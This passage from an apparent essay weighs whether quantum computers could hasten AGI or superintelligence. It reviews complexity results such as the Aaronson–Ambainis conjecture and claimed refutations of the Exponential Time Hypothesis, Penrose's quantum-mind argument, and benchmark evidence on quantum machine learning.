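One way to factor 15 is to divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. That means 15 divides $7^4 - 1$, which equals $(7^2 - 1)(7^2 + 1)$, or 48 × 50. The largest factor 15 shares with 48 is 3, and the largest it shares with 50 is 5.

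For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. Shor's algorithm computes the remainders for a superposition of exponents. It then applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes add up only at strings that reveal the period. This works because the sequence of remainders repeats exactly. A list with one right item in a random place has no such pattern to exploit.

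The best known classical factoring methods are far slower than Shor's algorithm on large numbers, but they always finish, so Grabowska and Gunia's remark that factoring was impossible "in finite time" before Shor is incorrect. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method can't exist.

Quantum computers could factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption, but people don't use factoring to think. Quantum computers are also well suited to simulating molecules and materials, because these are quantum systems themselves. An AI could use either ability as a tool, as it uses a calculator now.

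### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis tried to make precise the idea that exponential gains need special structure. They used the query model, which counts only how many bits of the input an algorithm looks at. They conjectured that if a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question with few queries, a classical algorithm can estimate its answers on most inputs with not many more queries.

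They reduced this to a statement about polynomials. If a quantum algorithm makes $T$ queries, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial $p$ in the input bits, with degree at most $2T$ and values between 0 and 1. The influence of bit $i$ is the average squared change in $p$ when that bit flips:

$$\text{Inf}_i(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(p(X) - p(X^i))^2\right]$$

Here $X$ is a random input and $X^i$ is the same input with bit $i$ flipped. The conjecture is that unless $p$ is nearly constant, at least one bit has considerable influence. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives a lower bound of $(v/d)^7$ on this influence for a polynomial of degree $d$ whose variance is at least $v$. Earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially as the degree grew.

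A classical computer can read an influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat with the most influential bit of the polynomial that remains. The bits' total influence is at most $2T$, so on most inputs the polynomial soon becomes nearly constant, with a value close to the quantum algorithm's probability of answering "yes".

The theorem rules out an exponential gain in this setting, but it allows large smaller ones. Turturean's bound on the number of classical queries is

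$$\frac{(4T)^8}{\varepsilon^{14}\,\delta^{8}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which the estimate may fail. For a quantum algorithm with 10 queries, and with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, this comes to about $7 \times 10^{34}$. No input that anyone could store has so many bits, so a classical computer would do better to read all of it. The bound may well be far from the true cost, but as it stands it doesn't tell an engineer whether a particular quantum program is worth running.

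The theorem also holds only for most inputs, not all. It doesn't rule out the exponential gain from Shor's algorithm, because repeating sequences are a minuscule fraction of all sequences. Photographs and English sentences are likewise a minuscule fraction of all bit strings, so the theorem can't exclude an exponential gain on the kind of data that AI systems learn from. Turturean extends the result to inputs whose bits each favour 0 or 1 independently, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph aren't independent. We can infer that, to get an exponential gain, somebody would have to find a structure in the data that interference can exploit. Ordinary regularities, such as neighbouring pixels tending to match, might not be enough.

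The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions. Blanc and colleagues point out that its counterpart for search problems, where the algorithm must produce a solution, is false. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry constructed a search problem on a completely random function that a quantum algorithm solves with few queries, while a classical algorithm needs exponentially many. So exponential gains don't always need a hidden pattern in the input, although this problem was designed to show such a gap and has no known use in AI.

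The proof is only weeks old, and Turturean, of the company Physical Superintelligence, discloses that instances of an unreleased Anthropic AI model produced the mathematics in software he had built. The paper comes with a version in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically, which leaves little room for error except in how people translated the conjecture into Lean. Blanc and colleagues, four theorists at MIT and Stanford who took no payment from either company, worked through the proof and wrote a simpler version with weaker exponents. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) takes another route but reuses a special case of Turturean's main inequality, so it is only partly independent. I would treat the conjecture as proved, with the small reservation that journal referees have hardly had time to look at it.

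### Classical algorithms can improve too

Comparisons between quantum and classical computers depend on the best known classical method, which can change. 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, is to decide whether a set of yes-or-no variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every classical algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero.

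OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation in late October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The fraction that multiplies $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed share of $n$. Grover's algorithm takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps when it searches all assignments and ignores how the conditions fit together. The new classical algorithms use that structure and would take fewer steps on large enough problems.

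"Large enough" here means far larger than any realistic problem. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type would gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. At realistic sizes, quantum search should therefore be compared with older classical methods. The best of these take about $1.31^n$ steps, fewer than the $1.41^n$ of blind quantum search. A quantum computer can combine Grover's idea with the classical method to reach about $1.14^n$, so it still helps, but most of the gain over trying every assignment comes from the classical method.

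The refutations are somewhat less settled than Turturean's proof. Genewein and colleagues call them "candidate refutations", and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says the two preprints "claim to refute" the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues, at MIT, treat it as false and have begun to rebuild the results that relied on it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, reports that OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound and that other theorists have posted simplified proofs. The blogger hadn't verified the proof but considered the hypothesis "toast". Impagliazzo, Paturi and the long-time sceptic Ryan Williams told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that they were helping to organise an independent review. In December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*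 (2026) still described the results as claims. The refutations are probably right, but the independent review is needed to confirm them.

Even if they are right, NP-complete problems haven't become easy. Whether P equals NP is still open. Brunner and colleagues think a slightly weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible. Under that hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero.

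### Does superintelligence need hypercomputation?

Grabowska and Gunia conclude from limits like these that quantum computers don't provide a route to superintelligence. Their main argument has the following form. They leave the assumption in the third line mostly implicit.

1. Creating superintelligence depends on increasing computing power.
2. Classical computers can increase their power only up to a limit.
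3. Quantum computers would help only if they could pass the limits on classical computing.
4. Mathematics and physics impose the same ultimate limits on every machine.
5. So quantum computers can't contribute to superintelligence.

Good arguments support the limits that quantum computers share with classical ones. The standard used here is the modest physical Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical device can compute. People have proposed devices that would violate it by sending results back in time, measuring with infinite precision or fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. Aaronson objects that all of these either change the known laws of physics or use phenomena that nobody has observed. The logician Martin Davis pointed out that such proposals usually assume something infinite from the start, such as an infinitely precise input.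 Physics seems to rule this out, because a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, a limit called the Bekenstein bound.

Quantum computers can be useful without breaking these limits. The confusion on this point comes partly from the term "quantum supremacy", which ordinarily means that a quantum computer has outperformed every classical one at some task. Grabowska and Gunia use it to mean solving problems that were previously unsolvable, so evidence against hypercomputation looks like evidence against any important quantum advantage.

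Human intelligence gives no sign of needing hypercomputation. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem will never stop, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it, and nobody has a method for telling whether any given program will stop. Definitions of superintelligence compare a system with people, so a system can qualify without doing anything uncomputable. The clearest example is a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster.

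People don't solve NP-complete problems perfectly either. For example, Eurasia Review recounts that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. By June, researchers had shown that no other route could be as much as 0.01 percent shorter. Proving that no shorter route existed at all took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine. A planner could have used Helsgaun's route in the meantime. Much of what we call intelligence consists of finding good answers without such proofs, so the difficulty of finding perfect ones is not much of an obstacle to it.

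This also weakens Grabowska and Gunia's case against quantum versions of Bayesian models, which are used to reason about uncertain causes and effects. They rightly doubt that a quantum computer can efficiently perform exact inference in a large model, a task at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. But they also cite findings that people settle for satisfactory answers. If people can be generally intelligent without exact inference, machines presumably can too.

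They also cite David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning or search algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. The theorems apply to brains as well as computers, but brains still learn well because the problems they meet are far from a random sample.

Their best argument doesn't depend on hypercomputation. A faster computer speeds up existing methods, and they see no sign that speeding up today's specialised algorithms would add the general reasoning those algorithms lack. Their example is reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Several studies found a quadratic speed-up in how the agent decides, but an agent that needs a million attempts in the real world still has to make them. Their evidence predates the general systems of 2026, so the claim that algorithms lack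 general reasoning needs updating, but the point about speed still holds. If quantum computers contributed only speed, they would shorten the usual route through AGI without providing a way around it.

Grabowska and Gunia conclude that superintelligence will not come "solely through quantum technologies", which is milder than their argument. Goertzel could accept this conclusion, because he expected several technologies to combine.

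### Penrose and the quantum mind

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose holds that human understanding is not computable, which would invalidate the comparison with human minds. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work, he based his argument on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, building on an idea of the philosopher John Lucas (1961). A simplified version of the argument has four steps.

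1. Suppose that some algorithm, $F$, captures everything a human mathematician can establish.
2. Gödel's theorem supplies a statement about arithmetic that is true if $F$ is consistent, but that $F$ can't prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that $F$ can't, and $F$ doesn't capture human understanding after all.

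Critics mostly attack the third step. To see that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that $F$ is consistent. Otherwise, the mathematician can prove only that the statement is true *if* $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can prove that too. But an algorithm for human reasoning would be enormous and, judging by human reasoning, full of mistakes, so nobody could know that it was consistent. I find this objection convincing. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes and that their reliable insights are what matters, but he would still need to show that they can always tell which insights are reliable.

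Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed a theory called Orchestrated Objective Reduction as a physical basis for non-computable thought. According to the theory, quantum superpositions occur in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape, and collapse through a process that depends on gravity. Penrose expects a future theory of quantum gravity to show that this process is not computable.

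The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the brain's warm, wet environment would destroy a superposition in a microtubule within about $10^{-13}$ seconds. Neurons take milliseconds to fire, at least ten billion times longer. Hameroff and colleagues redid the calculation with other assumptions and got 10 to 100 microseconds, which is still less than the time a neuron takes to fire.

Recent experiments have sustained interest in the idea, but they don't test its central claim or provide evidence of a non-computable process. Babcock and colleagues (2024) found that assembled microtubules re-emit ultraviolet light more efficiently than their separate building blocks, which fits a collective quantum effect. The experiment doesn't connect this effect to thinking. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness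 under an anaesthetic gas, though the drug could work by ordinary chemistry.

If Penrose were right, quantum computers would face the same limit as classical ones. They follow standard quantum mechanics, which a Turing machine can simulate, so they lack the undiscovered physics that his theory requires. His view counts against machine intelligence on any computer now planned and leaves it possible only on a device that uses that physics.

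A more modest quantum-mind hypothesis, in which the brain uses ordinary quantum effects to calculate quickly, would favour quantum computers. If it were true, classical emulations of a brain might be hopelessly slow and quantum ones feasible. Grabowska and Gunia object, following Aaronson, that people aren't good at the tasks on which quantum computers excel, such as factoring. This is suggestive but not decisive, since people are also bad at long multiplication, which ordinary circuits do easily. The decoherence times are a stronger objection. Experiments in which human choices follow the formulas of quantum probability give the hypothesis little support, because some classical processes produce the same patterns.

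### Quantum versions of universal AI

One can also start from a theory of intelligence and ask what changes when the agent is quantum. AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, stores its whole history as ordinary bits, copies them freely to try out plans, and assumes that observing the world doesn't disturb it. In *Quantum AGI*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) compare AIXI with an agent whose memory is a quantum state. They distinguish four cases, because the hardware and the algorithm can each be classical or quantum. A quantum machine can run a classical AGI, for example, and a classical machine can simulate a quantum one. They focus on the case where hardware and algorithm are both quantum.

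Such an agent could use Grover's algorithm in planning and interact with a quantum environment without first turning everything into classical bits. It would also face limits that AIXI doesn't. Measuring the environment would disturb it, and the agent would need many identically prepared copies of an unknown quantum state to learn that state fully.

The no-cloning theorem poses the biggest problem of these limits for an intelligence explosion. It shows that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Perrier and Bennett infer that an agent whose program or beliefs are stored in such a state could not duplicate itself, inspect its program, or revise the program by reading it out, improving it and writing it back. A Gödel machine, the self-rewriting design that Chalmers used as an example, has to revise its program this way. The argument that millions of copied AGIs might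 add up to a superintelligence also depends on perfect copying.

In many cases, engineers can get around this restriction by keeping a classical record of how to prepare the state. They can then prepare it again as often as they like, and they can edit the record. A quantum AI would probably keep most of its program as classical instructions, as quantum computers do now. No-cloning would then apply only to what the agent had learned and stored solely in quantum form.

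*Hamiltonian Formalism for Comparing Quantum and Classical Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a common mathematical language for classical and quantum agents. A Hamiltonian describes a physical system's energy and so determines how the system changes. Perrier writes an agent's Hamiltonian as a sum of terms for induction, reasoning, recursion, learning and other functions. In the classical version of reasoning, each broken logical rule adds an energy penalty, so the agent settles into a state that breaks none. The order in which the agent checks the rules doesn't matter in this version, but it can in the quantum one, because checking one proposition may disturb another. Perrier presents this as a framework and leaves it to later work to establish bounds on what such agents can do.

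Both papers apply established theorems about quantum systems to agents, but neither proves that a quantum agent would be more intelligent. Under Legg and Hutter's measure it couldn't be, because their environments are all classical and their formula ignores how long an agent computes between moves. A classical agent with unlimited time could simulate the quantum agent, act the same way and get the same score. A quantum speed-up could raise the score only if the measure also penalized computing time.

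## Tests of quantum machine learning

A quantum computer would speed up the arrival of AGI or superintelligence most directly if learning systems learned faster or better on it. The theorems allow exponential gains on data with the right structure. Some researchers have looked for such gains by running the linear algebra behind existing learning methods on a quantum computer, and others by training quantum circuits much as developers train neural networks.

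### Linear equations in logarithmic time

Many statistical methods work by solving linear equations. Fitting a straight line to data means solving two equations for two unknowns, the slope and the intercept. Larger models of this kind can have millions of unknowns. Mathematicians write the problem as $Ax = b$, where $A$ is a table of known coefficients, $b$ is a list of known results and $x$ is the list of unknowns.

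*Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) described an algorithm, HHL, whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of equations. HHL is this fast because it encodes lists of numbers in the amplitudes of qubits instead of writing them out. The amplitudes of 20 qubits can hold about a million numbers.

1. The computer prepares a quantum state whose amplitudes are the numbers in $b$.
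2. It splits this state into components that $A$ merely stretches or shrinks, and records each component's stretching factor in extra qubits.
3. It divides each component by its factor, which undoes the effect of $A$. This works only with some probability, so the computer may have to start again.
4. The amplitudes of the remaining state are the solution, $x$.

The output is thus a quantum state, not a list of numbers. Measuring it returns one position on the list, with a probability proportional to the square of the number there. *Quantum algorithms*, a 2015 overview, therefore says that HHL solves equations in a "peculiarly quantum sense". The state is still useful if the user only needs a summary of the solution. For example, *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) points out that if every unknown is 1 or −1, the user can estimate the share that are −1.

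HHL takes roughly $\log(N)\, s^2 \kappa^2 / \varepsilon$ steps for $N$ equations, where $s$ is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of $A$, $\kappa$ is the condition number (the ratio of the largest stretching factor to the smallest), and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. A standard classical method, conjugate gradient, takes about $N s \sqrt{\kappa}\, \log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps on suitable tables. The figures below are for 10 non-zero entries per row and an error of 1%, and they ignore constant factors.

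| Equations | Condition number | HHL, per output state | Conjugate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 100 | 2 billion | 460 million |
| A million | 1,000 | 200 billion | 1.5 billion |
| A trillion | 100 | 4 billion | 460 trillion |
| A trillion | 1,000 | 400 billion | 1,500 trillion |

So even in theory, HHL beats classical algorithms only when the system is very large. *Quantum linear systems algorithms* (Dervovic, Herbster and colleagues, 2018) explains later versions whose running time depends less on the condition number and the error. There is good evidence for the exponential speedup. Harrow and colleagues showed that any quantum computation can be rewritten as a linear system problem, so a classical algorithm that always matched HHL could efficiently simulate every quantum computer.

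### The fine print

HHL inspired a series of quantum algorithms for clustering, classification and other work with large data sets. Aaronson's *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms: Read the Fine Print* (*Nature Physics*, 2015) sets out four conditions that must hold for the exponential speedup to be real.

1. The computer can load $b$ into a quantum state quickly.
2. The computer can apply $A$ quickly, which usually means that $A$ is sparse, with few non-zero entries in each row.
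3. The condition number is small.
4. The user needs only a summary of $x$, because reading out all $N$ numbers takes at least $N$ runs.

The first condition alone can erase the gain. Suppose that $b$ consists of a trillion measurements with no pattern to them, and that the condition number is 100. Loading $b$ once takes about a trillion steps, compared with the 4 billion in the table. Because the division in step 3 often fails, the computer has to load $b$ about 100 times, for a total of about 100 trillion steps. The classical method needs 460 trillion, so the gain falls from about 100,000 times to less than five. Those 100 trillion steps produce only one copy of the output, and estimating a summary to within 1% by simple repeated measurement takes around 10,000 copies, which makes the classical method about 2,000 times faster.

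A quantum random access memory (QRAM) would avoid this by storing the data once and letting the computer look up many entries in superposition. But Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) note in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that maintaining a QRAM takes so much classical hardware that the same hardware could often solve the problem directly.

HHL is also poorly suited to today's AI. A language model multiplies its inputs by large tables of learned weights and passes the results through nonlinear functions, and most of these tables contain few zeros. Training the model doesn't reduce to solving one big set of linear equations, so HHL could at most speed up a step within training.

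### How classical algorithms caught up

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which many people considered one of the best examples of a useful quantum speed-up. It works on a table of customers and products, and its running time grows with the logarithm of the table's size. Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate supervised by Aaronson, tried to prove that no classical algorithm could do nearly as well, but in 2018 she found one that did.

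Tang gave the classical computer the same kind of access to the data as the quantum computer had. Suppose a customer has rated only two films, one 3 and the other 4. Loading these ratings into a quantum state gives the films amplitudes of 3/5 and 4/5, so a measurement returns the first film 36% of the time and the second 64%. The memory that Kerenidis and Prakash had assumed keeps running totals of the squared ratings. With those totals, a classical computer can draw films with the same probabilities using ordinary random numbers.

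Her algorithm uses such draws to pick a small sample of customers and products. It works out the main patterns of taste from the sample, then draws a recommendation that fits them. This works because a few patterns explain most ratings, which the quantum algorithm also assumes. The classical algorithm is only polynomially slower than the quantum one.

Researchers call this dequantisation. Tang and others have since dequantised quantum algorithms for clustering, principal component analysis (finding the directions in which data vary most), support vector machines (a standard way to separate two classes) and linear equations with only a few main patterns. In *a setback for quantum machine learning*, the physics blogger dleykam (2021) took one of Tang's later papers as a reason to be cautious about claimed speed-ups in general.

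Dequantisation has limits, though. Tang's original bound on the running time contained very high powers, and Juan Miguel Arrazola and colleagues found in 2019 that such algorithms worked well in practice only under strict conditions, including very large tables with few main patterns. A quantum computer might therefore still offer a useful polynomial speedup. HHL has not been dequantised for sparse tables with many independent patterns, where the argument of Harrow and colleagues still applies.

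### Circuits that learn

The other approach, the quantum neural network, is more like deep learning. It is a circuit whose operations have adjustable angles. The input data set some of the angles, and training sets the rest. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times and averages the measurement results to get a prediction. A classical computer compares the prediction with the right answer, slightly adjusts the angles being trained and starts the next round.

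Adjusting an angle in the right direction requires the gradient, which is how much the error changes when the angle changes slightly. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google showed that in large random circuits nearly all gradients are exponentially close to zero. They called these flat regions barren plateaus.

Suppose the typical gradient halves with every two qubits added. At 50 qubits, it is about 0.00000003. Each run returns a random result, and the average of $m$ runs has an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so detecting the gradient takes about $10^{15}$ runs. At a million runs a second, that is about 36 years for one adjustment of one angle. Gradients can become tiny in ordinary neural networks too, but a classical computer calculates them directly and can rescale them, while a quantum computer has to estimate them from noisy samples.

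Some circuit designs provably avoid barren plateaus. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, a 2023 paper by Marco Cerezo and colleagues, argues that the plateaus arise because a circuit spreads its information over an exponentially large space, where any one measurement captures almost none of it. The known remedies, such as shallow circuits or circuits with a strong symmetry, keep the relevant information in a much smaller space. But if that space is small and its location is known, a classical computer can usually track the information in it. Most of the circuits that people can train would then not need a quantum computer.

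Cerezo and colleagues based this on the standard designs and did not claim to have proved it for every possible circuit. They allowed that the classical simulation may first need some data from a quantum computer. They also left open whether a clever choice of starting angles could put a circuit in a region with usable gradients, even if most of its landscape is flat. *Benchmarking memory and nonlinear processing capacity of quantum recurrent neural networks* (Viqueira and Gómez, November 2026) gives this idea a little support. It reports that the quantum models had better capacity when they could find a good starting point.

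Elies Gil-Fuster and colleagues gave a stronger reply in 2024. They constructed circuits that can be trained but that classical computers cannot efficiently imitate, under common assumptions about which problems are hard. They did not address whether such circuits are useful. The pattern that Cerezo and colleagues described therefore has exceptions, but it remains a problem for anyone who hopes to scale up a general-purpose quantum network as developers scaled up language models.

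### Comparisons with ordinary models

Researchers can't determine from theory alone how well quantum models learn from ordinary data, so they also run tests, mostly by simulating the models on classical computers. A model small enough to simulate can't show a speed advantage, but the tests can show whether quantum circuits suit the data better than classical models do.

Published results make quantum machine learning look promising. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) reviewed 55 papers on quantum machine learning that used "outperform" in their titles or abstracts. About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three found that it did not.

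Selection could explain much of this. In their thought experiment, 100 researchers each try 20 quantum models, publish the best and compare it with one classical model. The true average accuracy is 55% for the quantum models and 65% for the classical ones. Although nobody cheats, the published quantum models average 74% because each researcher has discarded 19 weaker ones.

Bowles and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by choosing their models before seeing any results. They started with about 3,500 papers, kept the influential ones that proposed a testable classifier, and drew a random sample. This gave them 12 quantum models, which they tested on 160 data sets from six kinds of task. The tasks included recognising shrunken images of handwritten digits, telling bars from stripes, and separating points with a flat boundary. They compared the quantum models with standard versions of three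 classical ones: a simple neural network, a support vector machine and a small convolutional network (a type designed for images). They tuned the settings of every model, which took 540 training runs per data set for one quantum model.

The classical model came first overall in each of the three families. The quantum models did not catch up on harder problems, and nearly all of them did badly on the flat boundary, supposedly the easiest task. One of the weakest was a circuit designed to avoid vanishing gradients. With 16 input features, it has only seven adjustable parameters, too few to learn much, which is an example of the trade-off Cerezo and colleagues had in mind.

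Bowles and colleagues then removed the entanglement from some models. Entangled qubits have a joint state that can't be described one qubit at a time. Without entanglement, each qubit can be treated separately, so a classical computer can easily simulate the circuit at any size. The simplified models often did as well as the originals or better. The best quantum neural network, a hybrid with classical layers before and after the circuit, did no worse without entanglement. Two other models did worse, so entanglement may help some designs, although a better circuit without it might have matched the originals.

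The three researchers work at Xanadu, which builds quantum computers, so they had no commercial reason to want this outcome. The study's weakness is its small scale. The largest circuit had 18 qubits, and the researchers warn that results on small data sets are weak evidence about large ones. Neural networks also looked unimpressive on small problems before developers had the data and computing power to scale them up.

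Newer tests have mostly had similar results. In *Quantum vs. classical*, Fellner, Kreplin and colleagues (2025) found that, on 27 prediction tasks based on three chaotic systems, quantum models often struggled to match simple classical ones of similar complexity. Viqueira and Gómez found that quantum and classical models performed comparably on small problems, but the classical models improved more as the memory grew.

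Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning*, compared seven pairs of quantum and classical models and deliberately kept the classical ones small. The classical model was more accurate or more successful in every pair. The table shows six of the pairs. Models in the first four had to tell bars from stripes, and those in the last two learned by trial and error to reach a goal in a maze-like space with 64 positions.

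| Type of model | Quantum | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Basic neural network | 95.0% correct | 98.1% correct |
| Support vector machine (Pegasos version) | 90.6% correct | 95.6% correct |
| Convolutional network | 81.9% correct | 82.5% correct |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | 77.5% correct | 85.0% correct |
| Policy gradient | 88% of attempts succeeded | 100% succeeded |
| Q-learning | 94% of attempts succeeded | 100% succeeded |

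Some of these gaps mean little. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 160 images, in which case the scores of the two convolutional networks would differ by one image. Yu and colleagues also used only one random seed. In the last two rows, the quantum agents had 109 and 66 parameters against 422 for each classical agent, so they did fairly well for their size. They took hundreds of times as long to train, mostly because simulating qubits is slow.

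Two studies are more favourable to quantum models. *Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026) reports that quantum models recognised handwritten digits more accurately than classical ones, and that their lead grew with more data or more features. Bowles and colleagues saw no such trend, so this result would be important if it held up. But they also explain why this data set, MNIST, is a poor test for quantum models. Researchers usually have to shrink the images first, and at 4 × 4 pixels about 70% of the test images also appear in the training set. The other study, a finance benchmark also called *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (2026), found that quantum models did better on some forecasts where the circuit suited the data, while classical methods stayed ahead on others.

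Such results are hard to compare because researchers use different comparison models, data and measures of success. The survey *Quantum Circuit-Based Learning Models* (2026) concludes that the field still lacks standard benchmarks. On balance, though, the tests designed most carefully to be fair favour the classical models.

Quantum agents are at a similarly early stage. In *Quantum Agents for Algorithmic Discovery*, Kerenidis and Cherrat (2025) trained agents on a few simulated qubits to rediscover Grover's search algorithm and other known results. Each training run took less than ten minutes. According to *Quantum Agents* (Sultanow, Tehrani and colleagues, 2025), the company Kipu Quantum already has a metric for the boundary between "classical and quantum superintelligence". The metric is about when an optimisation problem is worth sending to a quantum computer, so it has little to do with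 superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### Where quantum learners provably win

Researchers have proved that quantum computers have an advantage on some learning problems. In 2021, Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme constructed one such problem from the discrete logarithm, a problem related to factoring that Shor's methods also solve.

A small version of the task uses the remainders when powers of 2 are divided by 11. The first five powers give 2, 4, 8, 5 and 10, and the next five give 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. The learner sees some of these numbers labeled "first half" or "second half" and has to label the rest. Listing all the powers is easy with 11, but the full version uses a prime hundreds of digits long. Its labels look random to any efficient classical learner, provided that discrete logarithms are as hard as cryptographers believe. A quantum computer can recover the order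 of the powers, and the learner then only has to find the point that divides the two halves.

This proves that quantum learners can have an exponential advantage on ordinary, classical data. But the task hardly resembles learning a language. Its pattern is a code designed to be undetectable without one particular calculation, whereas people and classical networks learn the patterns of language from examples.

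In 2022, Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues demonstrated another kind of advantage, in learning from quantum experiments. A physicist normally measures each copy of a quantum system separately, and each measurement destroys information that a different measurement might have revealed. Their method stores copies in a quantum memory and measures two of them together. For some properties, the number of experiments needed then grows in proportion to the system's size, instead of exponentially as it does without quantum memory. They showed a large advantage on real hardware, using up to 40 noisy qubits.

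The data here are quantum states, so the result doesn't apply to text. It could matter for an AI that does physics or chemistry, which could learn more from each experiment. Even that role is uncertain. In his 2024 blog post *And yet quantum computing continues to progress*, Aaronson suggested that advances in classical AI might make the quantum simulation of chemistry and materials increasingly unnecessary, as AlphaFold may already have done for protein folding.

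In 2025 Huang and colleagues at Google claimed a "generative quantum advantage". A generative model learns a probability distribution from examples and produces new ones, as a language model does with text. They designed circuits that can be trained without barren plateaus but whose outputs are hard for a classical computer to reproduce, which makes the work a reply to Cerezo and colleagues as well. On a 68-qubit processor, they learned distributions of bit strings that they argue are beyond the reach of classical computers.

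The format is close to language modelling, but the target distributions came from quantum circuits. People write text with brains that, as far as anyone can tell, don't rely on quantum computation, so producing text is unlikely to require a quantum computer. This doesn't quite rule out a quantum advantage in learning from text, because a pattern can be easy to produce but hard to discover, as with the discrete logarithm. But nobody has found such a pattern in language, and classical models already learn language very well.

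### A memory advantage on classical data

The claim most relevant to AI came in April 2026. Zhao and colleagues, some of whom work at Google or the quantum company Oratomic, proved that a small quantum computer can learn from a stream of ordinary data that a much larger classical memory could not handle. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, needs no QRAM.

The quantum computer uses each example once and discards it. In the simplest case, there are 1,000 possible items, each labelled 0 or 1, and the computer receives a million random examples. Each time an item labelled 1 comes up, the computer rotates the phase of that item's amplitude by 0.18 degrees. Each item comes up about 1,000 times, so the rotations add up to about 180 degrees, which flips the amplitude's sign. Items labelled 0 don't change. The superposition now contains the labels in a form a quantum algorithm can use, although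 the computer never stored the list.

Such a sketch can be used for only one lookup. An algorithm that makes $Q$ lookups on $N$ items with total error $\varepsilon$ needs about $NQ^2/\varepsilon$ examples. Zhao and colleagues proved that this cannot be improved in general, so the method is useful only for algorithms that need few lookups.

They applied it to linear equations, classification with a flat boundary, and principal component analysis. For a problem of size $N$, the number of qubits the quantum computer needs grows only as a power of $\log N$. A classical machine whose memory grows like $N^{0.99}$ cannot do the same job with the same number of examples. If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, the number of examples such a machine needs grows faster than any fixed power of $N$. Unlike the proof for discrete logarithms, this one doesn't depend on unproven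 assumptions about which problems are hard.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated the savings on real data, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. Fewer than 60 logical qubits could do work that required classical methods to store 10,000 to a million times as many numbers. These estimates come from classical simulations and the method's proven convergence, not from a quantum computer. The comparison used general-purpose classical methods, so one designed for a particular data set might do better.

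The quantum computer's advantage is in memory, not speed. It still has to take in about $N$ examples, and a classical computer that can store the data finishes in a comparable time, or sooner, because its operations are faster. The impossibility proof for classical machines uses specially constructed data, although the quantum method works on any data that meet its conditions. Saving memory has no practical value for a collection of film reviews, which fits easily on a laptop. It would matter more for instruments that produce more data than anyone can keep, such as particle colliders.

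The qubits must also hold their state through the whole stream, and the control system must accept new examples during the computation, as Markidis (2026) points out in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*. He tried a version that prepares the circuits in advance and used it to match related DNA sequences. The matching needed relatively few examples, but the circuits were still too deep for current machines, and preparing them in advance gives up the guaranteed memory advantage. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026), a follow-up on related methods, notes that correlated examples increase the number needed by a factor that reflects how often the same information recurs.

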